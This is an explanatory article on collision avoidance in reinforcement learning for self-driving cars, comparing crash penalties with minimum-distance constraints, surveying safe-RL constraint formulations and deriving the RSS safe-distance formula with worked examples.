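# Collision avoidance as a minimum-distance constraint in learning systems for self-driving cars

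## Background: learning to drive by trial and error, and what a distance limit is

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The software acts, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts its behaviour to earn higher scores later. When the software drives a car, some of the errors are collisions, so much research concerns how to prevent them, both during and after training. One approach is a minimum-distance constraint, which requires that the gap between the car and every other road user never fall below a stated value.

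Suppose a car driven by a learning system, known as the ego vehicle, is travelling at 10 metres per second on a two-lane road and comes up behind a car travelling at 5. The gap is 20 metres and shrinks by 5 metres every second, so it will close in four seconds. The system can brake and follow, or it can move into the next lane, where another car may be approaching from behind. Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving*, train their systems on a similar simulated road, where the ego vehicle has a top speed of 10 metres per second and the surrounding traffic is slower.

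The state is what the system knows about the situation at one moment. In Yan and colleagues' system, the core of the state is the position, speed and heading of the ego vehicle and of four neighbouring cars, those ahead and behind in its own lane and in the adjacent lane. An action is what the system chooses to do: speed up, hold speed, slow down, move left or move right. The system chooses an action every eighth of a second, so it makes 32 choices in the four seconds before impact. The policy is the learned rule that turns each state into an action.

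The reward is the score that follows each action. *SMARLA* (2023), a study of safety monitoring for learning agents, uses typical values in a three-lane highway task: up to 0.4 for driving fast, 0.1 for keeping to the rightmost lane and −10 for a collision, all rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. An episode is one attempt at the task. In *SMARLA*, an episode ends at a crash or after 30 time steps. Yan and colleagues cap episodes at 320 steps, or 40 seconds of driving.

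The system does not try to maximise the next reward alone. It maximises the expected value of a sum,

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and γ a discount factor that makes distant rewards count for less. With the value of 0.99 that Yan and colleagues use, a crash 32 steps ahead still counts at about 72 per cent of its full weight, so the consequences of failing to brake do reach back to the moment of decision. But the system has to find out what those consequences are. Nobody gives it the rule "slow down behind slower cars". In the common family of methods that Yan and colleagues use, it keeps an estimate of the total reward that each action will bring, and corrects the estimate as results come in.

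To learn, the system must try actions whose outcomes it does not yet know, which is called exploration. Usually, it picks a random action with some probability ε and otherwise picks the action with the highest estimated value. In *Autonomous Highway Driving using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), ε starts at 1, so every choice is random, and falls to 0.2 over the first 7,000 of 10,000 episodes. An episode can last 200 decisions, so even late in training, about 40 decisions in an episode of that length are random.

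A random choice does not depend on the gap, so a system six metres behind a slower car is as likely to accelerate as to brake. Early in training, the choices that are not random are also unreliable, because they rest on estimates drawn from almost no experience. The plain learner that Yan and colleagues used for comparison received rewards for speed and penalties for collisions, and its rate of collision-free training episodes on the two-lane road was 0.000. Collisions usually become less frequent with practice. In *Adaptive Behavior Generation for Autonomous Driving using Deep Reinforcement Learning with Compact Semantic States* (2018), a highway agent's collision rate fell during training and was 2 per cent in test runs of the finished agent.

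### Where the training happens

The consequences of an unsafe action depend on where the system takes it. In a simulator, a collision wastes computing time, but the program simply ends the episode, puts the car back on the road and starts again. This makes it practical to train systems that crash very often. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Learning to Mastery*, ran three standard algorithms for a million steps each in a driving simulator and counted one unit for every collision with a vehicle or obstacle. The average totals ranged from about 7,400 to about 45,000. A policy trained in simulation may drive worse on the road than in the simulator if real traffic, sensors and road surfaces differ from the simulated ones.

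In a second setting, called offline reinforcement learning, the system does no driving during training. It learns from logs of the states, actions and results that other drivers produced. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) presents this method as a promising way to avoid the safety problem in self-driving. The system cannot hit anything while it learns, and a violation in the logs is one more example to learn from. However, the logs contain results only for the actions that the drivers took. If a driver pulled out, the log doesn't show what would have happened if the driver had braked. A policy trained this way can also steer the car into situations that the recordings never covered, a weakness that *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) attributes to the lack of interaction with a real environment.

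A lack of crashes in the training data is a particular problem. *Optimizing Trajectories for Highway Driving with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compares agents trained on data with different shares of samples that ended in failure, meaning a collision or a departure from the road. The agent trained without failures never learned to avoid collisions and lasted about five seconds. Performance was best when roughly 30 per cent of the samples were failures. With too many, the agents became cautious and had trouble reaching high speeds. Logs of ordinary driving contain a far smaller share of failures because dangerous events are rare.

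The third setting is a real car with a safety driver, who sits at the controls and takes over when something is about to go wrong. A violation here can injure someone. If the driver is quick enough, the consequence is mainly an interruption, because the attempt ends and the car has to go back to a valid starting position. *Learning to Drive in a Day* (Kendall, Hawke and colleagues, 2018) reported the first use of deep reinforcement learning (the kind that uses multi-layer neural networks) on a full-sized car. The car was a small electric two-seater, driven on 250 metres of private road with a limit of 10 kilometres per hour. When it acted at random, the driver had to step in every 7.35 metres on average. During training, the car explored by adding random variation to its steering and speed commands. Wider variation covers more situations but is harder for the driver to anticipate, so Kendall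 and colleagues had to weigh its usefulness against the driver's comfort.

Seven years later Li and colleagues trained a vehicle on the campus roads of Tianjin University, among pedestrians, bicycles and other vehicles. For the first 10,000 steps, about 17 minutes at ten decisions per second, its behaviour was highly random and the supervisor often took over. By 80,000 steps it completed the training route alone. As in simulation, the vehicle drove worst at the start, but here a human had to correct its errors.

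Recent work mixes these settings. Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* that reinforcement learning often needs millions of interactions, which are costly and unsafe to collect on real roads. They see it as mainly useful for refining a policy that can already drive, rather than training one from scratch. In *Beyond Safe Execution*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) first train a policy on recorded demonstrations. It then continues to learn on an uncrewed ground vehicle, while separate software corrects potentially unsafe actions before the vehicle carries them out. In *Learning from Mistakes*, an expert takes over to prevent accidents, and the researchers then rebuild the dangerous scenes in simulation, where the trial and error happens. A policy that starts from demonstrations skips the phase of purely random driving but still explores, and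 Li and colleagues cite the risk of collisions during exploration as their reason for protecting the vehicle throughout.

### The distance limit

A minimum-distance constraint can be written in one line. Let dᵢ(t) be the gap between the ego vehicle and road user i at time t, and let d_min be the required distance. Then

dᵢ(t) ≥ d_min for all t and all i.

Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, describe collision avoidance in essentially this form, with the aim that no collision ever occurs, "even during learning". The car must keep the required distance at every moment and from every obstacle. A drive with an average gap of 30 metres fails if the gap once drops to 3, and plenty of room ahead does not make up for too little at the side. The required distance may be fixed or grow with speed.

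With a limit of 10 metres, the ego vehicle in the scene above has two seconds instead of four to match the slower car's speed or leave its lane, because the gap shrinks from 20 metres to 10 in that time. It must also stay at least 10 metres from the car approaching in the next lane, which may make changing lanes impossible.

Much of the technical literature expresses such limits as costs. Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of constraints that must hold at every step, require that

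C(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ≤ w

for every step from a state sₜ, through an action aₜ, to the next state sₜ₊₁. The distance limit fits this form if the cost C is d_min minus the gap in the next state, and w is zero. The cost is then positive exactly when the gap is too small.

A car can break the distance limit without colliding. Yan and colleagues count a collision when the gap reaches zero, and separately define the safe distance as the spacing at which the following car can still avoid a crash if the car ahead brakes as hard as it can. Under a 10-metre limit, for example, an ego vehicle 8 metres behind another car has broken the limit but may still have time to recover.

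Published figures do not always separate collisions from near-collisions. In *Vision-based Autonomous Driving for Unstructured Environments Using Imitation Learning* (2022), the "collision rate" counts near-collisions, in which a vehicle in a parking lot headed towards an obstacle and was stopped when it came within half a metre of it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports no collisions throughout training for a left turn at a T-junction, but it also plots the smallest distance to other traffic in each trial. The cluster of trials with distances under 10 metres disappeared after about 7,000 training iterations, a change that a collision count would not have shown.

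Other road users can also break the limit. A car that cuts in may leave a gap of 4 metres whatever the ego vehicle does, and Yan and colleagues include such forced lane changes in their harder tests. The formula has no exception for these cases. To satisfy it at all times, a system has to avoid situations in which someone else's manoeuvre would leave it with no acceptable action, or the designers have to state which behaviour by others they assume will not happen.

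### Safe once trained, or safe during training

The phrase "for all t" does not specify whether the constraint applies during training or only afterward. Training produces a succession of policies, each a revision of the one before, and Zhao and colleagues sort methods into two categories by which of these policies must obey the constraint. "State-wise safety after convergence" applies only to the policy that remains once learning has settled, so the system may hit the slower car any number of times during training. "State-wise safety during training" applies to every policy, including the first, so the system must keep its distance even before it has learned the consequences of getting too close. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022) makes much the same distinction between "safe deployment" and "safe exploration".

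Methods that aim for safety after convergence can explore unsafe states and learn from them, and they need fewer assumptions about the environment, but Zhao and colleagues find that they usually have no theoretical guarantee. Safety during training often requires a good deal of prior knowledge, because something other than the untrained policy has to determine which actions are safe. The survey considers the weaker form, safety after convergence, valuable where the risks of early mistakes can be contained, which is true of a simulator but not of a public road.

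The term "safe reinforcement learning" can refer to different forms of safety, applied more or less strictly. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicles through Parallel Constrained Policy Optimization* (2020) uses a definition that covers both learning and deployment, but calls its own algorithm "approximately safe" rather than strictly safe.

A designer can handle collisions with a penalty, which is subtracted from the reward when a crash or near-crash occurs. The system learns to avoid crashes because they lower its total reward. A designer can instead impose a constraint, which limits the actions or policies the system may use. In *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving* (2019), an agent restricted to safe actions never receives the collision penalty.

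## Why a penalty for crashing is not the same as a limit

Suppose that training can produce two policies for the overtaking scene. Policy A always completes the overtake, except that it crashes once in 10,000 attempts. Policy B drops back whenever the adjacent lane is busy, so it completes only 95 per cent of its attempts, but it never crashes. A completed overtake earns 1, an abandoned one earns 0 and a crash costs 100. The average scores are

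A: 0.9999 × 1 − 0.0001 × 100 ≈ 0.990

B: 0.95 × 1 = 0.95

Training maximises the average, so it favours A. The penalty is a hundred times the reward, but it applies so rarely that it lowers A's average by only 0.01, whereas B's caution lowers its average by 0.05.

The preference flips only when the penalty passes about 499. If A crashes once in a million attempts, it flips at about 50,000. The threshold is roughly the reward lost by being cautious, here 0.05, divided by the probability of a crash. A designer would need both numbers to set the penalty in advance, and neither is available before training. The threshold also rises as A gets safer, so eliminating the last few crashes takes the largest penalty. A constraint that forbids crashes rules out A at any crash rate above zero, however much an overtake is worth.

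Any penalty therefore sets how much progress makes up for a crash, whether or not the designer has thought about it. In *SMARLA*'s highway task, before rescaling, the penalty for one collision cancels the reward from 25 steps of fast driving. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examines reward functions from 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving. One of its checks finds the crash risk at which taking a gamble and declining it score equally under a reward function, and compares that risk with what people would accept. Most of the reward functions failed this check.

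Rewarding distance directly still lets the system give up distance in exchange for other rewards. Thirteen of the 19 publications added rewards for behaviour that usually goes with good driving, and one of these rewarded larger distances from other vehicles. Knox and colleagues also point out that such rewards and penalties can backfire. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages the car from moving away from a driver who is behaving unpredictably.

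### Rare crashes and noisy scores

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016) argue in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* that making the penalty very large creates a different problem. They also use overtaking as an example. Let the return, R, be the total reward of one episode. R equals −r if the episode contains a crash and lies between −1 and 1 otherwise. If a crash has probability p, it contributes −pr to the expected return. When pr is much smaller than 1, this term is negligible compared with the ordinary rewards, and a reckless policy can have a higher expected return than a careful one. To reduce the crash probability to p, the designer must therefore make r much larger than 1/p.

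Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest a target of p = 10⁻⁹, one crash in a billion episodes. Take r = 10¹⁰, so that pr = 10, ten times the largest ordinary reward. Their Lemma 3 gives the effect on the variance of the return:

Var[R] ≥ pr² − (pr + 1 − p)² ≈ pr²

The proof starts from the variance of R, which is the mean of R² minus the square of the mean of R. Crashes alone contribute pr² to the mean of R², and the mean of R is at most pr + 1 − p in absolute value. With the numbers above, pr² is 10¹¹ and the subtracted term is at most 121. The standard deviation is therefore about 316,000, while the mean lies between −11 and −9. Averaging over n episodes divides the standard deviation by the square root of n, so a learner would need about 4 × 10¹³ episodes to measure the mean with a standard error of 0.05, the size of the difference that B's caution made.

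On average, a billion of those episodes pass before the first crash. An episode in the paper's merging task lasts about 25 seconds, so a billion of them amount to roughly 800 years of driving. Until a crash occurs, the data contain only ordinary rewards and the size of r makes no difference. The same thing happens on a smaller scale with policy A, which has a 90 per cent chance of getting through 1,000 attempts without a crash. If it does, its measured score is a perfect 1, whether the penalty is 100 or 100 billion. When a crash does occur, it dominates the batch average. With r = 10¹⁰, a single crash in a batch of a million episodes shifts that average by 10,000.

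Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use a policy-gradient method, which adjusts the policy's parameters in the direction that raises the expected return. It estimates this direction by weighting each episode's actions by that episode's return, so that actions from high-scoring episodes become more likely. Widely varying returns therefore make the estimated direction noisy.

A standard way to reduce the noise is to subtract a number, called a baseline, from the return. The estimate stays correct on average as long as the baseline does not depend on the action chosen. This works well when returns have a large part in common. For example, if they all lie between 98 and 102, subtracting 100 leaves small numbers. Here, though, the returns are either close to zero or −10¹⁰, and no single baseline is near both. A baseline that varied with the situation could in principle do better, but the learner would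 have to estimate it from crashes, which it almost never sees. In the paper's analysis, the variance moves from the return to the baseline.

The argument is strongest late in training, because crashes become scarcer as the policy improves. Yan and colleagues' plain learner crashed in every episode on the two-lane road, so it had plenty of examples to learn from. The 1/p estimate also assumes that the learner meets dangerous scenes only through ordinary driving, but a simulator can stage them more often. The calculation explains why a penalty struggles to take a policy from rare crashes to almost none, but it doesn't show that a penalty is useless early in training.

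### Learned goals and an unlearned planner

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that hard constraints belong outside the learning process. They split the policy in two:

π = π_T ∘ π_D

The learned part, π_D, turns the state into a set of goals called "Desires". The planner, π_T, turns these goals into a path for the car and involves no learning.

The goals are a target speed, a position across the road and a label for each nearby vehicle (give way to it, take way from it or keep an offset). The planner looks for a path of ten points, a tenth of a second apart. It adds up penalties for missing the goals and picks the path with the lowest total among those that satisfy the constraints. For example, if another car is labeled "give way", a path is penalized unless the ego vehicle reaches the point where the two paths meet at least half a second after the other car. The planner can accept a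 larger penalty on one goal to reduce the penalty on another, but the path must always stay on the road, and no point on it may be close to where another vehicle is predicted to be at about the same time. This last condition is a minimum-distance constraint.

In the overtaking scene, the learned part can still set the goal of taking way from a car in the next lane. If every path that achieves this passes too close, the planner returns a different path and the overtake fails. Failed overtakes are common, so the system can learn from them, without a crash, that the goal was a poor choice. With no crash penalty in the return, R stays between −1 and 1, and its variance cannot exceed 1.

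The paper also shortens the learning problem, because the variance grows with the number of decisions in an episode. The learned part of the system makes a series of small choices: whether to change lane, whether to go now or push towards the lane marking, what to do about speed, and how to label each vehicle. Once it has decided to change lane, it can learn the labels from episodes of two or three seconds instead of 25.

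There is little evidence that this works in practice. The paper reports a test in a simulated "double merge", where vehicles arrive from both sides and some have to cross to the other. The learned part began by imitating human drivers and then practised against other simulated cars. The software and data were proprietary, the method was not compared with others, and the paper describes the test as a demonstration rather than a reproducible experiment.

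The safety of the design also depends on the planner, whose predictions of other vehicles may be wrong. In the experiment it planned one second ahead, and a path that is clear for one second can still end where a collision is unavoidable. At 16 metres per second, the speed assumed for the merge, a car braking at 8 metres per second squared takes two seconds to stop. A planner that checks only the next second therefore needs a further condition on where the car ends up.

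### Average budgets and every-step limits

Replacing a penalty with a constraint does not necessarily rule out trade-offs, because some constraints permit them. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven common forms. Five of them use a cost c(s, a), a number between 0 and 1 that measures how unsafe it is to take action a in state s, and the other two specify a set of unsafe states instead. The most popular form is the average-cost constraint:

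E[ Σₕ γ_cʰ c(sₕ, aₕ) ] ≤ ξ

Here h counts the steps of a drive, γ_c is a discount factor for costs, E is the average over all the drives that the policy might produce, and ξ is the budget. The every-step constraint is

P[ c(sₕ, aₕ) ≤ ξ ] = 1 for every step h

where P is a probability. The average-cost constraint limits the mean of a total. The every-step constraint limits the cost at each moment of each drive, with no exceptions that have any chance of occurring.

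Suppose, for example, that the required distance is 10 metres and the cost is the shortfall as a fraction of that distance. The cost is 0 at 10 metres or more, 0.1 at 9 metres, 0.8 at 2 metres and 1 at contact. It must not go below zero, because when costs are summed, spare room at some steps would cancel out violations at others. The simpler cost used earlier, the required distance minus the gap, is negative whenever the gap exceeds the required distance, which is harmless if the constraint applies at every step.

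In this example, the budget is 1 per drive, without discounting, and the car makes eight decisions per second. The table compares three policies over 100 drives. The last column applies an every-step constraint with ξ = 0.1, so the gap may never fall below 9 metres.

| Behaviour over 100 drives | Average cost per drive | Within the average budget of 1? | Never below 9 metres? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap of 9 metres for 12 steps in every drive | 1.2 | No | Yes |
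| Gap of 2 metres for 50 steps in 2 drives, no shortfall in the other 98 | 0.8 | Yes | No |
| Collision in 11 drives, no shortfall in the other 89 | 0.94 | Yes | No |

A policy that is always slightly too close exceeds the average budget, but one that occasionally tailgates at 2 metres for six seconds stays within it. So does a policy that crashes in 11 per cent of drives. In those drives the ego vehicle closes on the car ahead at 5 metres per second, so the gap shrinks from 10 metres to zero in 16 steps, at a total cost of 8.5. This is lower than the cost of a tailgating drive, which is 40, because the crash ends the episode and no further cost builds up. A designer could add a large extra cost for contact, but would then have to decide how large to make it, as with a penalty.

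A policy that satisfies an every-step constraint also satisfies a matching average budget. *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) shows that a limit of w at each step implies a discounted total of at most w(1 − γᴴ⁺¹)/(1 − γ), where H is the index of the last step. For a drive of 320 steps, with γ = 0.99 and w = 0.1, that total is at most about 9.6. The reverse does not hold, because a budget of 9.6 admits a policy that has the 8.5-point collision in every drive.

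A third form lies between these two and is easy to mistake for the every-step constraint. It requires the expected cost at each step to stay within a threshold, so it applies at every step but still averages over drives. If the threshold is 0.01, one drive in 100 can have the maximum cost at a given step, provided that the other 99 have none. The method in *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* aims to satisfy its constraints "in expectation", and its guarantees apply to this average, which makes them much weaker than the every-step constraint for a single car on a single drive.

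The distinction between average and every-step constraints disappears when the budget is zero. Costs cannot be negative, so their total can average zero only if every cost is zero, in every drive, with probability 1. Wachi and colleagues give a way to follow this through a drive by tracking the remaining budget η, which starts at ξ and changes by

ηₕ₊₁ = (ηₕ − cₕ) / γ_c

The drive stays within its total budget exactly when no step uses more than the budget that remains. If the remaining budget η starts at zero, it stays at zero, so every step must be free of violations, and careful driving earlier or later cannot offset one.

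Wachi and colleagues note that constraints that must hold with probability 1 usually lead to lower rewards. There may also be no policy that satisfies them, for example if other cars can cut in without restriction. Even so, Zhao and colleagues regard the every-step form as the natural one for collision avoidance, because whether a car is too close depends on the current situation and not on the history of the drive.

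### When a large penalty is enough

The theoretical case for penalties is also strongest when the budget is zero. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) prove that, under certain conditions, for any penalty above some finite value, every optimal policy is safe and achieves as much reward as any safe policy can.

The proof relies on the safe set, the states from which some sequence of actions avoids failure forever. A car travelling at 10 metres per second, 3 metres behind a stationary lorry, has not crashed, but it is already outside the safe set because it cannot stop in time. The theorem assumes deterministic dynamics, meaning that the current state and action fully determine the next state. It also assumes that any car outside the safe set fails within N steps, whatever it does.

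A car that leaves the safe set crashes within N steps. It may collect some reward before then, but that reward is bounded, and at least a fraction γᴺ of the crash penalty remains after discounting. A large enough penalty therefore makes every situation outside the safe set worth less than any situation inside it, so an optimal policy never leaves the set.

The required penalty depends heavily on the discount factor γ, because a learner with a low γ gives little weight to a crash several seconds away. For rewards between 0 and 1 per step and N = 32 steps (four seconds at eight decisions per second), Massiani and colleagues' formula gives a sufficient penalty of about 40 when γ is 0.99, about 315 when it is 0.9, and about 52 million when it is 0.6.

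Penalising an early sign of failure is therefore better than penalising a late one. If penalising the loss of a required distance instead of the collision cuts N from 32 steps to 16, the sufficient penalty at γ = 0.9 falls from about 315 to about 51. So a distance threshold can be useful even to a designer who prefers penalties.

The penalty needed also depends on the other rewards. In a simulated satellite task, Massiani and colleagues found that any positive penalty was enough when the only reward was for reaching the target state. When they rewarded the satellite for being near the right position regardless of its speed, it needed a penalty of 111, because it could still collect reward after failure had become unavoidable. When they subtracted reward for high speed and thruster use, it needed a penalty of 136. By the same reasoning, rewarding a car for speed as it closes on another vehicle,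 or subtracting reward for the braking that keeps it safe, raises the penalty it needs.

This result assumes a deterministic world, whereas the overtaking example involved chance, so the necessary penalty grew without limit as crashes became rarer. If a state and an action fully determine what happens next, Policy A's one crash in 10,000 would come from an identifiable situation, and the optimal policy would avoid the overtake in that situation and complete the rest. In traffic, the crash may instead depend on whether an unseen driver brakes, which the ego vehicle's state does not reveal. The penalty then has to be large enough to make up for the crash's small probability.

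Massiani and colleagues expect their result to extend to uncertain dynamics if the safe set contains only situations from which the car can stay safe whatever disturbance occurs. That set may be empty, because no position on a public road is completely safe if other drivers may do anything at all. In that case, they expect penalising failure to damage performance, and they recommend a constraint that bounds risk instead. A penalty keeps its guarantee only under the same kind of assumptions about other road users that a distance limit needs.

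### When no fixed penalty will do

Penalties have a different problem when the designer tolerates some risk. If the acceptable crash rate for policies A and B is one in 20,000, the best choice is to use A for half of the attempts and B for the other half, which completes about 97.5 per cent of overtakes and just meets the limit. No penalty makes this mixture the only optimum. With a penalty below 499, A scores higher, so the optimum is to use A every time, at twice the permitted crash rate. Above 499, the optimum is to use B every time, which is safer than required. At exactly 499, the two policies tie, and so does every mixture of them.

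Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, found the same problem in a simple patrol task. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two outer regions and as much of the rest as possible in a central one, which it must cross to move between the outer two. It can do this by choosing between its two available moves at random with equal probability. Now suppose that the agent earns 1 per step in the centre and a fixed weight per step in each outer region. No choice of weights leads it to the right answer. If both weights are below 1, it spends half its time in the centre, the most that the layout allows. If one weight is above 1 and larger than the other, it stays in that region permanently. If both equal 1, every policy earns the same.

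This seems to contradict an earlier result by some of the same researchers. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved an equivalence between average-cost constraints and weighted penalties. For a weight λ, they consider the best achievable value of

reward − λ × (cost − budget)

A policy within the budget loses nothing from the second term, so this value is never lower than the best reward available within the budget. The duality gap is the difference between the two when λ is chosen to make this value as low as possible. Paternain and colleagues show that the gap is zero if rewards are bounded and some policy stays strictly below the budget.

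The overtaking example satisfies both results. With λ = 499 and a budget of one crash in 20,000, the expression equals about 0.975 for A, B and any mixture of them, which is also the reward of the best permitted mixture. The weight gives the correct value but does not identify the correct policy, because A achieves that value too, even though it breaks the budget. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues give the same explanation for their patrol task, where the policies that are optimal for the best weights include the right one but also many wrong ones.

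The proof of the zero gap relies on the fact that any two policies can be mixed to give a third whose reward and cost lie exactly between theirs, so the curve of best trade-offs has no dents. Outside this setting, the curve can have dents, and no penalty weight selects a solution inside one. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give a small example in which the problem is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and 90 degrees, with sin x at most 0.5. The answer is 30 degrees. Minimising cos x + c sin x instead gives 90 degrees for any weight c below 1 and 0 degrees for any weight above 1.

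Uncertainty about the environment can also create a duality gap. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which a transition probability is known only to lie within a range. The gap in this example is positive and closes when the range shrinks to a single value. The probability that another driver will yield is likewise known only within a range.

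Calvo-Fullana and colleagues propose letting the weights vary while the agent operates. The agent observes the current weights as part of its state, and each weight rises while its requirement is unmet. In the patrol task, the agent switches between leaving a region at once and staying there, and its time in each region averages out to the required third. The guarantee covers only long-run averages. A car that alternated between following too closely and hanging far back could satisfy it, so the method does not ensure a minimum distance.

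These failures of fixed weights all involve a constraint with some slack, and they are evidence against using penalties to meet an average budget, but not against using them to enforce a limit that allows no violations. Under such a limit, the optimal policy does not need to mix safe and unsafe behaviour, and Massiani and colleagues' theorem shows that a penalty can work. Paternain and colleagues' theorem does not cover a zero budget, because it requires a policy that stays strictly below the budget and no policy can have fewer than zero violations. Ramirez and colleagues exempt classical penalty methods, which penalize only violations, from their criticism. The case for a strict distance limit over a penalty must therefore rest mainly on what happens before a learner reaches the optimum.

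### The optimum and what a learner finds

Massiani and colleagues' theorem applies to exact solutions. A real system represents its policy and its estimates with a neural network, which cannot adjust the value of one situation without affecting similar ones, so a huge penalty just outside the safe set can distort the estimates just inside it. Massiani and colleagues say that their analysis no longer holds in this case and leave open whether a finite penalty still ensures safety. They also warn that very large penalties can lead to poor exploration and numerical trouble. Any penalty above the threshold is enough for an exact solution, but in practice the smallest one that works is preferable, and the designer rarely knows where the threshold is.

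Finding the right penalty weight takes repeated training. Ramirez and colleagues describe a tuning problem, similar to those in image classification, in which half of a neural network's parameters had to be zero.

Searching for the right penalty took seven complete training runs, but a constrained method can solve the same problem in one. Such a method typically uses a Lagrange multiplier, a penalty weight that increases during training while the constraint is violated and decreases when it is satisfied with a margin.

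Constraints are also affected by the shortage of data. A learner that estimates its crash rate from experience needs the same billion episodes whether it uses the estimate in a penalty or in a constraint. After a thousand drives without a violation, the true rate could still be as high as one violation in 330 drives, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a constraint satisfied on training data may fail on new data. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues avoid the problem because their planner checks distances directly instead of learning from crashes that they are bad.

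Short distances give a learning system more violations to learn from than crashes do. If a car comes within 10 metres of another in one attempt out of 100 and crashes in one out of 10,000, the first distance violation comes after about 100 attempts on average, and the first crash after about 10,000. This helps a penalty on short distances as much as it helps a constraint, so it is a reason to measure distance but not to make the minimum distance a hard limit.

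Penalties have also worked well in some experiments. Massiani and colleagues cite a benchmark on Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks, in which penalty methods found policies that satisfied the constraints and outperformed specialised algorithms such as constrained policy optimisation. A well-chosen penalty can compete with such algorithms when violations are common enough to learn from.

The equivalence results have little bearing on the training period. Massiani and colleagues state that they study the optimal policy, not how to learn safely. A penalty affects the policy only after the learner has experienced the penalised event or seen it in recorded data.

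A stated limit is also easier to check. A regulator or an engineer can tell from a limit of 10 metres, but not from a penalty weight of 499, how close the car will come to a cyclist, and anyone with a record of the drive can test whether the car kept to the limit. Ramirez and colleagues argue that lowering a penalty weight relaxes a safety requirement while looking like routine tuning.

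## How much distance is needed

A fixed limit such as 10 metres cannot suit every speed, because a car's stopping distance grows with the square of its speed. A car that brakes at b metres per second squared from a speed of v metres per second takes v/b seconds to stop. It averages v/2 over that time, so it travels v²/(2b) metres. If it brakes at 4 metres per second squared, it needs 12.5 metres to stop from 10 metres per second and 78 metres to stop from 25 metres per second (90 kilometres per hour). A 10-metre gap is ample in a traffic jam but far too short on a motorway. A 60-metre gap would be reasonable on the motorway, but in a slow queue it would leave room for several cars to move in.

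Time headway is the gap to the car ahead divided by the ego vehicle's speed, so a fixed headway requires a larger gap at higher speeds. One value from the literature on adaptive cruise control, the driver-assistance function that follows the car ahead, is 1.8 seconds. At that headway, the required gap is 18 metres at 10 metres per second and 45 metres at 25 metres per second.

A headway works well when both cars travel at the same speed and brake equally hard. Their braking distances are then equal, so the follower needs only the distance it covers before it starts to brake. A headway of 1.8 seconds is therefore enough for any follower that starts to brake within 1.8 seconds.

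A fixed time headway fails when the car ahead is much slower, because the rule ignores that car's speed. At 25 metres per second, a 1.8-second headway allows the self-driving car to come within 45 metres of a stationary queue. Even if it responds in half a second and brakes at 8 metres per second squared, it needs 51.6 metres to stop. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) notes that driver-assistance systems typically rely on rules of thumb such as a two-second gap, which can be too cautious or too optimistic.

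The third option is to calculate the gap from how both cars brake. Yan and colleagues do this in their highway experiments, with separate conditions for a car ahead and a car behind. The best-known version is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from the driver-assistance company Mobileye.

### The RSS distance, term by term

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, present RSS as a mathematical interpretation of the legal duty of care. They start from the rule that a driver should not hit the car ahead, and ask how much room the driver needs if that car suddenly brakes hard. In the worst case they consider, the ego vehicle is accelerating when the car ahead brakes and keeps accelerating until it responds.

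Suppose both cars travel at 25 metres per second. The ego vehicle takes ρ = 0.5 seconds to respond, accelerates at up to a = 2 metres per second squared during that time, and then brakes at at least b_r = 4. The front car brakes at up to b_f = 8.

During the response time ρ, the ego vehicle covers v_r ρ + ½aρ², where v_r is its initial speed and a is its acceleration. This is 12.5 metres at its initial speed plus 0.25 metres from accelerating.

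It is then travelling at v_r + aρ, or 26 metres per second. Braking to a stop from that speed takes (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_r), which is 84.5 metres.

The front car also moves forward while it brakes. From its speed v_f it covers v_f²/(2b_f), or 39.1 metres, and the ego vehicle can use that stretch of road too. The required gap is the ego vehicle's total distance minus the front car's:

d_min = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_r) − v_f²/(2b_f)

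With these numbers, d_min is 58.2 metres. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

The first published version of the formula made the distance too long by ½aρ², which is 25 centimetres in the example. Braun (2018) explains in *Minimum safe distance* that it treated the ego vehicle as travelling at its highest speed throughout the response time. Braun also points out that the correct distance leaves the cars touching when they stop, and proposes adding a tolerance for lawmakers to set.

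The required gap depends heavily on the ego vehicle's brakes and response time. If it brakes at 6 m/s² instead of 4 m/s², the gap falls from 58.2 to 30.0 metres. If it brakes at 4 m/s² but takes a full second to respond instead of half a second, the gap rises to 78.1 metres. The car covers only about 13 metres in the extra half-second, but the gap grows by almost 20 metres because the car also has to brake from a higher speed.

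The next table compares the three rules when both cars travel at the same speed. The RSS column uses the original values.

| Speed of both cars (m/s) | Fixed gap (m) | 1.8-second headway (m) | RSS (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 9 | 5.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 18 | 14.1 |
| 25 | 10 | 45 | 58.2 |
| 30 | 10 | 54 | 79.1 |

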